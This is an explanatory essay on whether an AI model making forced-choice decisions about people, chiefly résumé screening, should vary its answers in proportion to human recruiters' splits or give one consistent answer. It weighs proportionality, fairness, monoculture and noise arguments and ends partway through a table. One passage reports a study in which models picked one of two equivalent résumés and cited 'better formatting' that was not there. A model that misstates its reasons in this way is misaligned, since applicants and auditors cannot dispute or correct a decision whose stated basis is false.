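# Distributional pluralism in forced choices: should a model's decisions vary as human decisions do?

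## What it means to match human decisions when only one answer is allowed

An AI model has distributional pluralism if, over many uses, it gives each possible answer about as often as a chosen group of people would. The term comes from research on pluralistic alignment. Alignment research tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, and the pluralistic branch starts from the observation that people's values differ, so there is often no single set of intentions to align with. Distributional pluralism is clearly useful when a model stands in for people, for instance to try out a survey before paying respondents, but it is much more contentious when the model decides something about a person.

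Suppose 100 recruiters each read the same borderline job application alone, and 40 would advance it to an interview while 60 would reject it. The employer then gives the task to a language model, using software that accepts only "advance" or "reject" as a reply. A task like this, in which the model must return exactly one option from a fixed set, is a forced choice. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) had language models make a similar choice between two human candidates, and names résumé screening among the decisions that such systems may come to make. In the example, the recruiters are the reference population, meaning the people whose decisions the model should match, and their 40:60 split is the human distribution for this application.

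If 60 of 100 recruiters would reject an application and 40 would advance it, a model that always gives the majority answer rejects it every time, and its outputs don't show that 40 recruiters disagreed. A model that matches the recruiters' decisions would reject the application in 60% of its replies and advance it in 40%. Each reply is still one word, so the disagreement is visible only across many replies.

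### The definition and its two companions

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a proposed roadmap for the field, gave the definition in words: for a given prompt, the model is as likely to provide a response as the reference population is. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the same condition as a formula:

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

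The question x is here the application and the instruction to screen it, and y is one possible answer, such as "advance". P is probability, M is the model, H is humans, and the vertical bar means "given". The reference population is g. Once everyone agrees whose decisions count, g can drop out of the notation, which leaves P_M(y | x) ≈ P_H(y | x). For "advance", the right-hand side is 0.40.

The "approximately equal" sign matters because researchers can only estimate P_H from a sample. If 40% of 100 sampled recruiters make a given choice, the true share among all recruiters could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 50%.

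Sorensen and colleagues also describe two other kinds of pluralism. An Overton-pluralistic model includes every reasonable answer in its response (the name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that the public finds acceptable). Asked about the borderline candidate, it would explain why some recruiters would interview her and others would not. A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from a specified perspective.

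A forced choice rules out Overton pluralism, because both "advance" and "reject" are reasonable here and the reply can give only one. Sorensen and colleagues note that their Overton framework needs long-form responses and that short answers may call for another concept. This limit matters because today's training tends to put variety into long answers. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* compares models before and after alignment training on open-ended questions, and finds that they shift toward longer responses, each covering what several samples from the earlier model would have contained. A one-word reply has no room for that material. The employer could also ask for a memo on both sides, which might help a human reviewer, but the software would still act on the one word.

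Steering requires someone to choose a perspective, and it still works when only one answer is allowed if that perspective settles the case. The instruction "Decide as a recruiter who insists on five years' experience" yields a rejection for someone with three. "Decide as hospital recruiters would" may yield no definite answer, because hospital recruiters disagree too. Sorensen and colleagues make this point about moral quandaries, where a named ethical framework can leave a single faithful answer but the members of a named population can still disagree. In that case, steering has only narrowed the reference population, and the model must still determine how often to give each answer for the smaller group.

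Sorensen and colleagues list simulating populations, piloting surveys and studying culture as the uses of distributional pluralism. They add that its randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control. Extending the definition from imitating people to making decisions about them needs its own argument.

### Where a model's probabilities come from

According to *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), a language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, sampling each token from a probability distribution over its whole vocabulary. If the model must answer at once with a single token, the forced choice is one such sample. The option probabilities are the probabilities of "advance" and "reject" just before that token is sampled.

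Temperature is a setting that reshapes those probabilities. The model computes a score for each token, called a logit (z). *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which the probability of a token at temperature T is exp(z/T) divided by the sum of exp(z/T) over all tokens. At T = 1, this is the model's own distribution. As T falls toward zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, so at a temperature of zero the model always gives its most probable answer. Raising T above 1 makes the probabilities more even.

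With two options, the formula divides the logarithm of the odds by the temperature. Suppose the model puts 90% on "reject" at T = 1. Its odds are 9 to 1, with a natural logarithm of about 2.20. The recruiters' odds are 1.5 to 1, with a logarithm of about 0.41, so a temperature near 5.4 would produce their 60:40 split. But the same temperature applies to every application. One that the model rejects with 99% probability, for example because the candidate lacks a required licence, would advance 30% of the time. Jo (2026) points out in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* that temperature also cannot reverse the order of the options. If the model leans toward "advance" where recruiters lean toward "reject", raising the temperature moves it closer to 50:50 but never past it.

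In practice the dial can do less than one might expect. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model had to name the single best album, over and over. Only two albums ever came up. The leader, *The Dark Side of the Moon*, took 90% of the answers at temperature 0.8, 88% at 1.3 and 82% at 2.0. (When the question was open, the same album had generally come third or fourth, so forcing one answer changed which answer came out on top.)

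Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and random sampling during that reasoning may largely settle the answer before the final word. How often the model would choose "advance" is an average over all the lines of reasoning it might have produced, so the final token's probabilities after one of them do not reveal it. Users of several recent commercial models also cannot set the temperature. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists sampling parameters among the things removed in Claude Sonnet 5. *Options and Reasoning Effort*, from the documentation for the Nette web framework, reports that the newest Claude models and OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 on return an error when a program sends a temperature, and that Gemini silently ignores it. Both documents are third-party accounts of these models.

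The remaining method is to submit the same application many times and count the replies. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, did this with about 2,300 everyday dilemmas, each offering two courses of action. They told the models to commit to one course, since models otherwise tend to hedge. They then drew 20 responses per dilemma at temperature 1.0 and compared the counts with the choices of ten people. Where the people split about evenly, a model's repeated answers still agreed with one another more than 91% of the time on average. Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of a model's underlying rate (a model that advances an application 40% of the time will usually advance it between 4 and 12 times in 20), but this sampling error is too small to explain such high agreement.

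A model that learned from the writing of millions of people can still answer uniformly because of its later training. Sorensen (2025), in *Pluralistic Alignment*, a lecture at Stanford, contrasts two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word of human text, and it does best by matching the proportions in that text. In a later stage, often reinforcement learning from human feedback, it learns to produce whichever answer has the highest predicted rating. If "reject" rates even slightly better than "advance", the model gets the most reward by rejecting every time, even when 40% of human decisions are "advance".

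There are other ways to get a distribution out of a model besides sampling and option probabilities. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared three methods: reading the option probabilities, having the model write 30 answers in a row, and having it state percentages. In a toy test, the model was given a coin's exact bias and told to simulate a flip. The option probabilities were badly wrong, while the 30-answer runs and stated percentages were much closer. For opinion surveys, stated percentages were the most accurate. But a model that reports "40% of recruiters would advance this" has described the human distribution without making a decision, and something outside the model would still have to draw one answer from it.

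### Measuring the gap

Total variation distance can measure how far a model is from matching human decisions. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities, and it is 0 when the distributions are identical. If a model always rejects and the recruiters have a 40:60 split between "advance" and "reject", the probabilities differ by 0.40 for each option, so the distance is 0.40. With only two options, the distance equals the gap between the two advance rates.

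Sorensen and colleagues used Jensen-Shannon distance for their own measurements. It compares each distribution with the average of the two, which is (0.2, 0.8) for the model's (0, 1) and the recruiters' (0.4, 0.6). For each distribution, the calculation multiplies each probability by the logarithm of its ratio to the corresponding average probability, then adds the results. With base-2 logarithms, the sum is 0.322 for the model and 0.151 for the recruiters. The mean of these sums, 0.236, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and its square root, about 0.49, is the distance. Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state which of the two quantities they report and in which base. In this example, natural logarithms would change the distance from 0.49 to 0.40, which a reader could easily mistake for the total variation.

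| Model's behaviour on the 40:60 application | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon distance (base 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Advances in 40% of draws | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Always rejects | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Always advances | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The coin scores well only because people happen to be divided on this application. A coin flip contains no information about the applicant, and on an application that 98 of 100 recruiters would reject, the coin's total variation distance from their decisions is 0.48. Scores on borderline cases alone therefore cannot distinguish a model that tracks human judgement from one that is merely noisy.

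A model can also be a small distance from the human distribution and still never give an answer that some people choose. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with three options, which people choose in shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and a model chooses in shares of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The total variation distance is only 0.10, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chooses. In screening, the missing option might be "hold for a second reading".

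### Each case, or only the overall rate

The definition applies to every question x separately. An employer is more likely to check only whether the model passes about the same fraction of applicants overall as the recruiters used to. A model can match that fraction even if, for every individual applicant, it differs from the recruiters in how often it would pass them.

If 40% of recruiters would advance each of five applications and 60% would reject it, the recruiters' expected advance rate is 40%. A model that always advances two of the five and always rejects the other three, perhaps because of some detail in the wording of the CVs, also has an advance rate of 40%. But its distance from the recruiters' split is 0.60 on each application it advances and 0.40 on each one it rejects. The average distance is 0.48, which is worse than the 0.40 of a model that rejects all five. A model with no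 randomness can therefore reproduce the recruiters' overall advance rate exactly without matching their split on any application.

The same cancelling can happen between groups of people. In a hypothetical example from Wu and Bodhwani, one group chooses option A 80% of the time, another group of the same size chooses it 20% of the time, and the model swaps the two rates. The combined choices still split evenly, but each group's distribution is off by 0.60.

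Experiments have found milder versions of this problem. Franke, Tsvilodub and Carcassi (2024), in *Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs*, ran a forced-choice game with 302 people, who had to pick one word to identify an object, or one object to fit a word. Predictions built from older language models (GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2) missed how human choices varied from one item to the next, but some ways of pooling the predictions fitted the totals adequately. Conjoint experiments, in which people choose between profiles that differ in several attributes at once, are closer to hiring. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) finds that models mimic fairly accurately how often people choose each attribute taken alone, but do not consistently reproduce which combinations people choose. On this evidence, averages alone would greatly overstate how well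 models match human choices, because a model can match people's average preference for skilled candidates and still miss how they weigh skill against country of origin.

Calibration is a standard test of a model's confidence, but it is misleading when people disagree about the answer. A model is calibrated if, among the predictions made with 60% confidence, 60% are correct. Where people disagree, "correct" usually means "agrees with the majority". *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) tested this measure on a task in which 100 people had judged how the sentences in each of many pairs relate. An oracle built to reproduce the human shares exactly on every pair had a calibration error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained classifier. In the borderline application, for example, the oracle gives "reject" 60%. Because the majority answer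 is "reject", the oracle is counted as right every time with only 60% confidence, and the difference is counted as error. Baan and colleagues propose measuring total variation case by case instead, but this requires many human judgements of each case, which few employers collect for a CV.

### The unit of draw

Even when the probabilities match on every application, "advance in 40% of draws" does not specify when a new draw takes place. The software could draw again at each call, so the same CV submitted twice might get two different decisions. It could draw once per employer and keep the result, or make a single draw that applies to every employer using the model. This choice is the unit of draw. All three options satisfy the definition and give the applicant a 40% chance at any one employer.

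Two systems can have the same individual probabilities but differ in how their outcomes are correlated. *Bias Cascade* (2026) proves this by constructing two systems in which every person picks each of two options half the time at every step. Letting one person see the other's earlier choice makes the pair more likely to agree in one system and more likely to disagree in the other.

In hiring, if the model makes a fresh random draw at each call, an applicant who submits the same CV three times to one employer has a 78% chance of at least one "advance". Resubmitting makes no difference if the model draws only once for that applicant at each employer. Whether employers share a single draw or each have their own also affects how often the same applicant is rejected by all of them.

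Each recruiter answered only once, so the 40:60 split in the human distribution shows how recruiters differ from one another, but not whether any one recruiter would change her mind on a second reading. If most would not, one draw per employer is the closest imitation of the old arrangement, in which each application went to one recruiter and stayed with her.

The unit of draw also determines what an outsider can check. An auditor who sends the borderline CV 100 times to an employer that keeps its first draw will see 100 identical replies, which a model that always gives the majority answer might also return. The auditor would have to compare many employers to see the 40%. If one draw applies to all employers, each application has only one outcome, and the auditor has to inspect the drawing procedure itself.

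## The case for matching the human distribution

If 40 of 100 recruiters would advance an application, a model that always gives the majority answer rejects it every time, just as it would if none of them would advance it. A model that matches the human distribution advances it 40% of the time, which gives those recruiters influence in proportion to their number.

### A proportional say

Legal and political theorists have proposed something similar for elections. Amar (1984) describes "lottery voting" for legislatures, in which people vote as usual and one randomly drawn ballot decides each seat. A candidate with 60% of the vote has a 60% chance of winning. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, calls this procedure democratic and egalitarian because every voter has an equal chance of deciding the outcome, although it isn't majority rule.

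Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply proportionality to the training of AI models in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. They consider two groups of evaluators who prefer different options and are almost equal in size. Reinforcement learning from human feedback and Nash learning, a game-theoretic alternative, both put all of the model's probability on the larger group's option. Nearly half the evaluators then have no influence, and a tiny shift in opinion flips the model from one option to the other.

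Sampling makes that second problem worse. If 51% of all recruiters would advance an application, about 38% of random samples of 100 recruiters would have a majority for rejecting it. A model that learned the majority answer from one of those samples would reject the application every time, whereas the advance rate of a model that matched its sample's distribution would typically be off by about five percentage points.

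Kim and colleagues' proportionality axiom requires that the probability of each option, divided by the share of people who rank it first, be at least some number α. When α = 1, the probabilities must match the shares. Social choice theorists call the rule that achieves this random dictatorship, because it picks one person at random and follows her first choice. The rule also limits manipulation, since a group that makes up 10% of the evaluators can't raise its favourite's chance above 10% by misreporting how it ranks the other options.

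Elections are an imperfect guide to hiring, though. Voters deserve a say because they will live under the winner. Recruiters judge applications on an employer's behalf, and applicants, who have no vote, live with the result. It is hard to see how outvoting 40 recruiters wrongs them in the way that permanently outvoting 40% of citizens might.

Even advocates of chance in voting attach conditions to it. Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, object that a 49% faction may be unable to influence any decision under majority voting. But they think lotteries are fair because the results average out over many decisions. A couple might toss a coin over everyday matters, but few people would recommend tossing one to decide which of them runs the household. In screening, a recruiter's opinions could average out over thousands of applications,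 but an applicant may have only a handful of chances.

Proportionality can also lower average satisfaction. Heitzig and Simmons simulated over 2.5 million group decisions and scored each voter's satisfaction from 0 for her least preferred option to 100% for her favourite. Satisfaction averaged 57% when a random ballot decided and about 67% under most of the majority methods. The borderline application shows why. Always rejecting it satisfies 60 recruiters, while matching satisfies 52 on average, because it satisfies 60 of them 60% of the time and the other 40 of them 40% of the time.

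Matching can also miss a compromise. Suppose the software allowed a ten-minute phone call as well. No recruiter would choose it first, but all of them like it almost as much as their first choice. A random ballot would never select the call. The two voting methods that Heitzig and Simmons recommend would select it every time, and they assign proportional chances only when no such compromise exists. So one can want minorities to have proportional power and still reject matching as the way to provide it.

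### What the disagreement might tell an employer

Sorensen and colleagues object that training on average preferences treats informative variation in human judgments as noise. On this view, a 40:60 split in human decisions is a fact about the application, and a model that returns only "reject" omits it.

Splits like this are common in opinion surveys. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) reports that in GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with answers from many countries, no answer has more than 60% support in 56.8% of question-country pairs. This is weak evidence of how often recruiters disagree, since screening applicants is a different task from answering an opinion poll. Majority votes can also mislead in data labelling. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) gives an example in which most annotators label one sentence as hate speech but not another with similar content. Annotators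 often disagree in systematic ways, so recording who disagreed preserves a consistency that the majority labels lose.

An employer could use this information to decide when a model should make no prediction or when to recommend a manual review, as *Dealing with Disagreements* suggests. *Crowd-Calibrator* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) likewise uses the distance between the crowd's labels and the model's own distribution to decide whether the model should abstain. Neither method draws an answer at random. A random draw hides the disagreement again, because an applicant who loses a 40:60 draw gets the same "reject" as one whom all 100 recruiters would turn down. If the software can send close cases to a person, doing so makes much better use of the split.

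It is also unclear how much of the variation in human decisions reflects considered views. *Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High Stakes Decisions* compared recruiting decisions by people and by AI systems, and found that a mixture weighted heavily towards random selection described the human patterns better. If that holds generally, some of the 40 recruiters may have no considered view for the model to preserve. Courts treat such variation as a failing. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) points out that the legal system aims for any competent jury or judge to reach the same decision.

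One essay, Unpredictable Patterns' *Human judgment and artificial intelligence*, does give a reason to value human variation in particular. It suggests, as speculation, that evolution may have shaped human randomness to help decisions more, on average, than pure randomness would. If so, copying human frequencies would be better than adding random noise.

Recruiters sometimes disagree because their employers want different things, not because anyone has made an error. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, mention companies that may want to hire locally, build more diverse teams or address past discrimination. They don't measure how much employers' ideas of merit differ, but the claim is plausible. It supports giving each employer a model that applies that employer's standard. Suppose 40 of the 100 recruiters work for firms that prefer local candidates and would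 advance this one, while the other 60 work for firms that don't. If each firm's model follows that firm's policy, the sector reproduces the 40:60 split without randomness. If every firm's model instead advances the candidate at random with 40% probability, the expected split is the same, but many firms get a decision that goes against their policy.

### One model in place of many judges

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) ask whether an arbitrary hiring criterion wrongs the applicants it excludes, and whether it matters how many employers use it. A single automated system can replace thousands of human decision-makers who each had their own criteria, whether good, biased or arbitrary. Creel and Hellman cite a report that over a third of Fortune 100 companies used the same candidate screener, HireVue.

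Creel and Hellman begin with a single employer, for instance one who interviews only candidates wearing purple shoelaces. They consider several meanings of "arbitrary" and settle on calling a rule arbitrary if, on the available evidence, it serves the employer's own aims badly overall. Wrongly rejecting one good applicant doesn't make a rule arbitrary, since every method makes errors. But on this definition the applicant's complaint looks odd, because she is claiming that the employer owes her a duty to pursue its own interests efficiently. Creel and Hellman see no reason to think such a duty exists.

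An employer can still wrong an applicant by rejecting her because of her race or breaking a promise about the selection criteria, but the wrong is then the discrimination or the broken promise. Demanding that the employer treat like cases alike does not help the applicant either. Two people are alike only with respect to some purpose, such as finding good widget makers, so her demand is again the complaint that the rule serves its purpose badly.

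The argument changes when many employers use the same rule. Suppose the few Williams College graduates in a model's training data all happened to be terrible employees, and the model learned to reject anyone who went there. A good applicant from Williams can try elsewhere if one employer uses the model, but she has few other places to apply if most do. Buying from different vendors may not help, because models trained on the same data can learn the same accidental patterns. In Creel and Hellman's example, image classifiers built on one popular dataset mistook a squirrel on a wet stone for a sea lion. How often shared hiring tools reject the same people is an empirical question, but the moral argument depends only on this being possible.

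Exclusion from a large part of the job market does serious harm, and Creel and Hellman hold that harm on this scale requires a justification. An arbitrary rule has none, since it doesn't even serve the employers who use it, while a rational rule has a weak one that may not be enough. The exclusion is therefore wrong because of its breadth, and arbitrariness matters only because it removes a possible justification. They don't try to prove that broad exclusion is wrong, which they say would take an article or a book of its own, but they point to theories of capability, autonomy and equality that would all give grounds for objecting to it.

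Their remedy is to choose at random among good classifiers. In their example, 1,000 people apply for a job and ten are the most qualified. Two equally accurate classifiers each find nine of the ten, but one misses Juan and the other misses Alice. An employer that picks one of the two at random for each decision gives both Alice and Juan a chance without losing accuracy. Each employer has to draw separately, because a single draw for the whole sector would shut out either Alice or Juan everywhere.

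This is a strong argument for varying decisions, but it doesn't depend on how often humans make each decision. Alice has an even chance because one of two equally accurate classifiers accepts her, regardless of what share of recruiters would. The ensemble also includes only classifiers that perform above a threshold, while matching the human distribution gives weight to every recruiter in the reference population, including those with poor judgement.

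The public may not welcome the remedy either. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) surveyed people about cases in which equally good models disagree. Respondents strongly opposed randomising over the possible outcomes, but they also strongly opposed the usual practice of using a single good model and ignoring the disagreement.

### Several routes to a job

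Jain and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks, the narrow places that people must pass through to reach opportunities. They use a thought experiment about a society that gives all the good things in life to warriors and selects them through a contest at age sixteen. Even if every child attends the same warrior academy from birth, so that nobody starts with an advantage, someone with a gift for music or scholarship has no way to succeed. Fishkin concludes that people need several routes to a good life and several ways of having their abilities assessed.

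A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and is strict, meaning closer to an absolute bar than to a mild preference. It is legitimate if it has a good justification. Jain and colleagues argue that severity can be reason enough to intervene, even when a bottleneck is legitimate. For example, a firm might not worry that its software rejects applicants with gaps in their employment. But if every firm's software does so, people who stopped work to care for children can't get a job anywhere, and no single firm can see this because it doesn't know whom its competitors reject. Jain and colleagues therefore want regulators to collect rejection data across the sector.

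They depart from Fishkin's picture of many institutions applying many standards. In their view, differences in models, criteria, procedures and decision-makers are valuable only as means of giving people of many kinds chances at opportunities they value. They imagine a rich society in which a single algorithm gives 99% of people a good life and excludes a different 1% each year. This society has one decision-maker and one criterion, yet it offers the plurality of opportunity they care about. By the same reasoning, a single hiring algorithm with some randomness could be enough.

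The bottleneck argument can also count against matching. If 95 of 100 recruiters would reject anyone with an employment gap, a matched model advances such applicants 5% of the time. They face almost exactly the same bottleneck as they did with human recruiters, and employers who wanted to advance more of them would have to depart from the human distribution.

### Who defends matching for real decisions

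Outright arguments for matching human frequencies in live screening decisions are hard to find. Sorensen and colleagues argue that AI systems should reflect human diversity and warn that algorithmic monoculture increases unfairness, but they mainly had simulations and surveys in mind and don't extend distributional pluralism to decisions about applicants. Kim and colleagues come closest. They want a model's choices to follow population shares, and their formal framework covers actions in decision-making tasks as well as written responses, but their experiments concern recommendations and language-model alignment. Creel and Hellman, and Jain and colleagues, discuss hiring directly and favour randomness there, but don't tie it to human shares. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) also favours randomness, on the ground that everyone with a claim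 to a resource should get some chance of it.

Perhaps the best argument for matching human shares in particular is a conservative one, that it preserves the chances people already had. Before the model arrived, the borderline applicant's file went to one recruiter, and if the employer assigned recruiters at random, she had a 40% chance of an interview. She keeps that chance if the model matches the human shares, but a model that always gives the majority answer reduces it to zero. Nothing about her or the job has changed, so it seems fair to ask the employer to justify the reduction. But this argument assumes that the old chances were acceptable, and some of them may have rested on prejudice.

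### Harmful answers and who rules them out

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a model that gives answers in proportion to their popularity will often give a common answer even if it is harmful. They suggest that a "window of reasonableness" might help. The model would then match people's choices only among reasonable options.

Suppose the screening software has a third option, to ask the applicant for a photograph before deciding. Of 100 recruiters, 55 would reject the application, 35 would advance it and 10 would ask for the photograph. The employer rules out the photograph because it invites judgement by appearance. The remaining shares total 90%, so the employer divides each by 0.90. The model then rejects the application 61% of the time and advances it 39%.

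Rescaling assumes that the ten recruiters who wanted a photograph would otherwise have split as the other 90 did. If all ten would have rejected the application, the correct figures are 65% and 35%. The employer could find out by asking those ten for their second choice.

The blog post *chancy elections* (2009) proposes a different remedy, which doesn't require anyone to judge what is reasonable. Under lottery voting, a fringe candidate with 1% of the vote would have a 1% chance of becoming president. To reduce that chance, the post proposes drawing votes until one candidate has come up n times. With n = 2 and a single rival, the fringe candidate's chance falls to about 3 in 10,000. The table applies this rule and the others to the screening example.

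| Rule | Reject | Advance | Ask for a photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 55% | 35% | 10% |
| Rule out the photograph and rescale | 61% | 39% | 0% |
| Draw until one option comes up twice | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| Always give the most popular answer | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Repeated drawing makes uncommon answers even less likely, whether or not they are harmful. Here it also lowers the chance of advancing, and as the number of draws, n, grows, the rule gets closer to always giving the most popular answer.

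Neither remedy detects when an acceptable answer was chosen for a bad reason. "Reject" has to remain available, but some recruiters may choose it because of an applicant's surname. If 10 of the 60 rejections in the original example were made for that reason, the employer would need to discard them, which would leave 40 of 90 decisions, or 44%, in favour of advancing. To identify them, it would have to know each recruiter's reasons. Otherwise the matched model copies the recruiters' group bias.

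Someone also has to decide which options are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. They mention three ways to draw the line: polling people about what is reasonable, setting a minimum level of support, and filtering from the top down. A 15% minimum would remove the photograph request, but it would also remove a well-founded view that only 10% of recruiters hold and keep any prejudice that most of them share. Polling is better for unpopular but defensible answers, because people can call an answer reasonable without choosing it. But it would not remove a prejudice that the respondents don't recognise as one.

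A top-down filter can exclude a popular prejudice, but it does so by letting someone else overrule the reference population. In hiring, discrimination law would determine some of the exclusions, and the employer or its software vendor would presumably choose the rest. Each exclusion changes applicants' chances, but applicants would have no say unless the procedure gave them one. In the photograph example, the employer's decision raised the applicant's chance of an interview from 35% to 39%, although no recruiter had changed her mind about the applicant.

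## The case for one consistent best answer

If two applicants send in equally good borderline applications, a model that matches the recruiters' 40:60 split and draws separately for each will advance one and reject the other 48% of the time, even though nothing in the files explains the difference. The main alternative to matching avoids this by having the model work out the best answer it can and give that answer every time the same case comes up.

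### Like cases, reasons and errors

Employers expect this kind of consistency from their staff. In an article excerpted by the Association for Psychological Science, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors describe a firm that lost a customer because employees in the same role were not interchangeable, as they should have been. Organisations assign cases to professionals more or less arbitrarily, and they count on identical cases getting similar treatment whoever handles them.

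An employer could technically meet this demand and still match the distribution of human decisions. Software can compute its random draw from the text of the application, so that identical files always get identical results. But moving a comma would produce a new draw, and so would comparing two equally qualified people, whose CVs will differ. Treating like cases alike means that differences in outcome should follow from relevant differences between applicants, which no random draw can ensure.

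A fixed rule also gives people reasons they can dispute or act on. If it rejects an applicant because the job needs five years' experience and she has three, she can dispute the count, challenge the requirement or reapply in two years. She has nothing to dispute if the employer tells her that 60 of 100 recruiters would have rejected her and that a random draw came out the same way.

A consistent model may still misstate its reasons. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, gave language models pairs of résumés with the same qualifications in different words. Some models picked one and cited its "better formatting" even though the formatting was much the same. Recruiters do something similar. Lerner and Bergman, in *Are recruiters better than a coin flip at judging resumes?*, asked 76 technical recruiters to judge engineers' résumés. The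 recruiters most often gave a missing skill as their reason for a rejection, but the best predictor of rejection was the lack of a well-known technology company on the résumé. Still, if a model follows a stable rule, an auditor can find it by changing one detail at a time. If the model's choices also include a random draw, the auditor has to repeat the same test many times.

A stable error is also easier to correct. If a model always rejects people whose degree has an unfamiliar name, then once someone notices one case, the employer can change the instruction and reopen every file it affected. A single bad rejection from a random draw doesn't help the employer find other errors, because noise is visible only in statistics, as Kahneman explains in The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise*.

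However, consistent errors can be harder to detect than inconsistency, which counts against giving one consistent answer. A passage from the book *Noise*, reprinted in Maria Shriver's *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, compares judgements to shots at a target. Someone looking at the back of the target, where the bull's-eye isn't visible, can see which team's shots are scattered but not whose aim is off. Similarly, an employer can find inconsistency by running the same case twice, but needs some idea of the right answer to find a consistent error. Until someone has that idea, the error affects the same sort of applicant every time.

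### What matching costs in accuracy

Always rejecting the borderline application agrees with 60% of recruiters, while matching their 60:40 split agrees with only 52% on average (0.6² + 0.4²). If p is the majority's share, matching lowers agreement by p − [p² + (1 − p)²], which simplifies to (1 − p)(2p − 1). This loss is zero at an even split and 8 percentage points at 60:40. It peaks at 12.5 points when three-quarters of recruiters agree and falls to about 2 points when 98 of 100 do.

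Accuracy is different from agreement with recruiters. Suppose there is a right answer, and given everything in the file, "reject" is right with probability q. A model that advances the candidate with probability a is right with probability a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q, or q − a(2q − 1). When q is above one half, raising a lowers the model's chance of being right, so the best choice is a = 0, which means always rejecting. Wagner and Abend (2026) illustrate this in *Express Your Doubts* with a biased coin. The most accurate way to predict its flips is to always name the more likely side, and a model whose predictions follow the coin's frequencies will be right less often. Statisticians call the rule that always picks the most likely answer the Bayes optimal classifier.

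The proof depends on q, which isn't necessarily the recruiters' 60%. Suppose that rejecting and advancing are equally likely to be right before anyone reads the file, and that each recruiter is right 55% of the time, independently of the others. Each of the 20 surplus votes for rejection then multiplies the odds that rejection is right by 0.55/0.45, which brings them to about 55 to 1, or 98%. Always rejecting would therefore be right 98% of the time and matching only about 60%, so matching would lose far more than 8 points of accuracy. But real recruiters share habits and make the same mistakes, so 60 of them can be wrong together, and 98% is much too high.

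If there is no right answer, q is undefined and the proof doesn't apply. Perhaps 60 recruiters want a specialist and 40 want someone who can cover several roles, and the applicant would do either version of the job reasonably well. "Always reject" still agrees with more recruiters, but that doesn't establish that a model should maximise agreement with a random recruiter, which depends on what the employer wants or whose view deserves weight.

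The best answer may also differ from the majority answer. Suppose the share of recruiters who would advance the application, 40%, does match the chance that the applicant is suitable, and that missing a suitable person is twice as bad for the employer as a wasted interview. Rejecting then has an expected loss of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and advancing has an expected loss of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The employer should therefore advance this application every time, even though most recruiters would reject it. Wagner and Abend describe a predictor as having two parts, a learned distribution and a decision function that turns it into one answer. An employer can therefore want a model to predict exactly how recruiters divide without wanting it to decide by sampling from that distribution.

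### How much human variation is noise?

Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue in *Noise* that much of the variation in professional judgement is error. They define noise as "unwanted variability of judgments" (quoted in a Hoover article for employers). Econlib's review of the book explains three kinds of noise using baseball umpires. Occasion noise is one umpire calling the same pitch differently on different days. Level noise is one umpire being stricter overall than another. Pattern noise is two equally strict umpires reacting differently to particular pitches.

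In their best-known example, which Sibony described to RNZ (2021), New Zealand's public broadcaster, 200 judges each proposed a sentence for the same case. The average was seven years, but two randomly chosen judges typically differed by about four years. Sibony puts hiring in the same category as sentencing and medical diagnosis, where we assume there is a true answer and so any variation around it must be error. If he is right, a model that reproduces the recruiters' 40:60 split also reproduces their errors.

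Evidence from hiring supports much of this. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, used records of 847 candidates for management jobs. Psychologists with doctorates had rated each candidate on seven dimensions, such as leadership and communication, and combined those ratings into an overall judgement. Yu and Kuncel compared these judgements with cruder ways of combining the same ratings, including weights that a computer picked at random. In one version the computer used the same random weights for all candidates, and in another it picked new weights for each candidate. They ran each version 10,000 times. The table gives each method's correlation with supervisors' later ratings of job performance, averaged across runs for the random weights.

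| How the seven ratings became one | Company A | Company B, first sample | Company B, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' own judgement | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| New random weights for each candidate | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| The same random weights for everyone | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Adding up the ratings | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best weights, fitted afterwards | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

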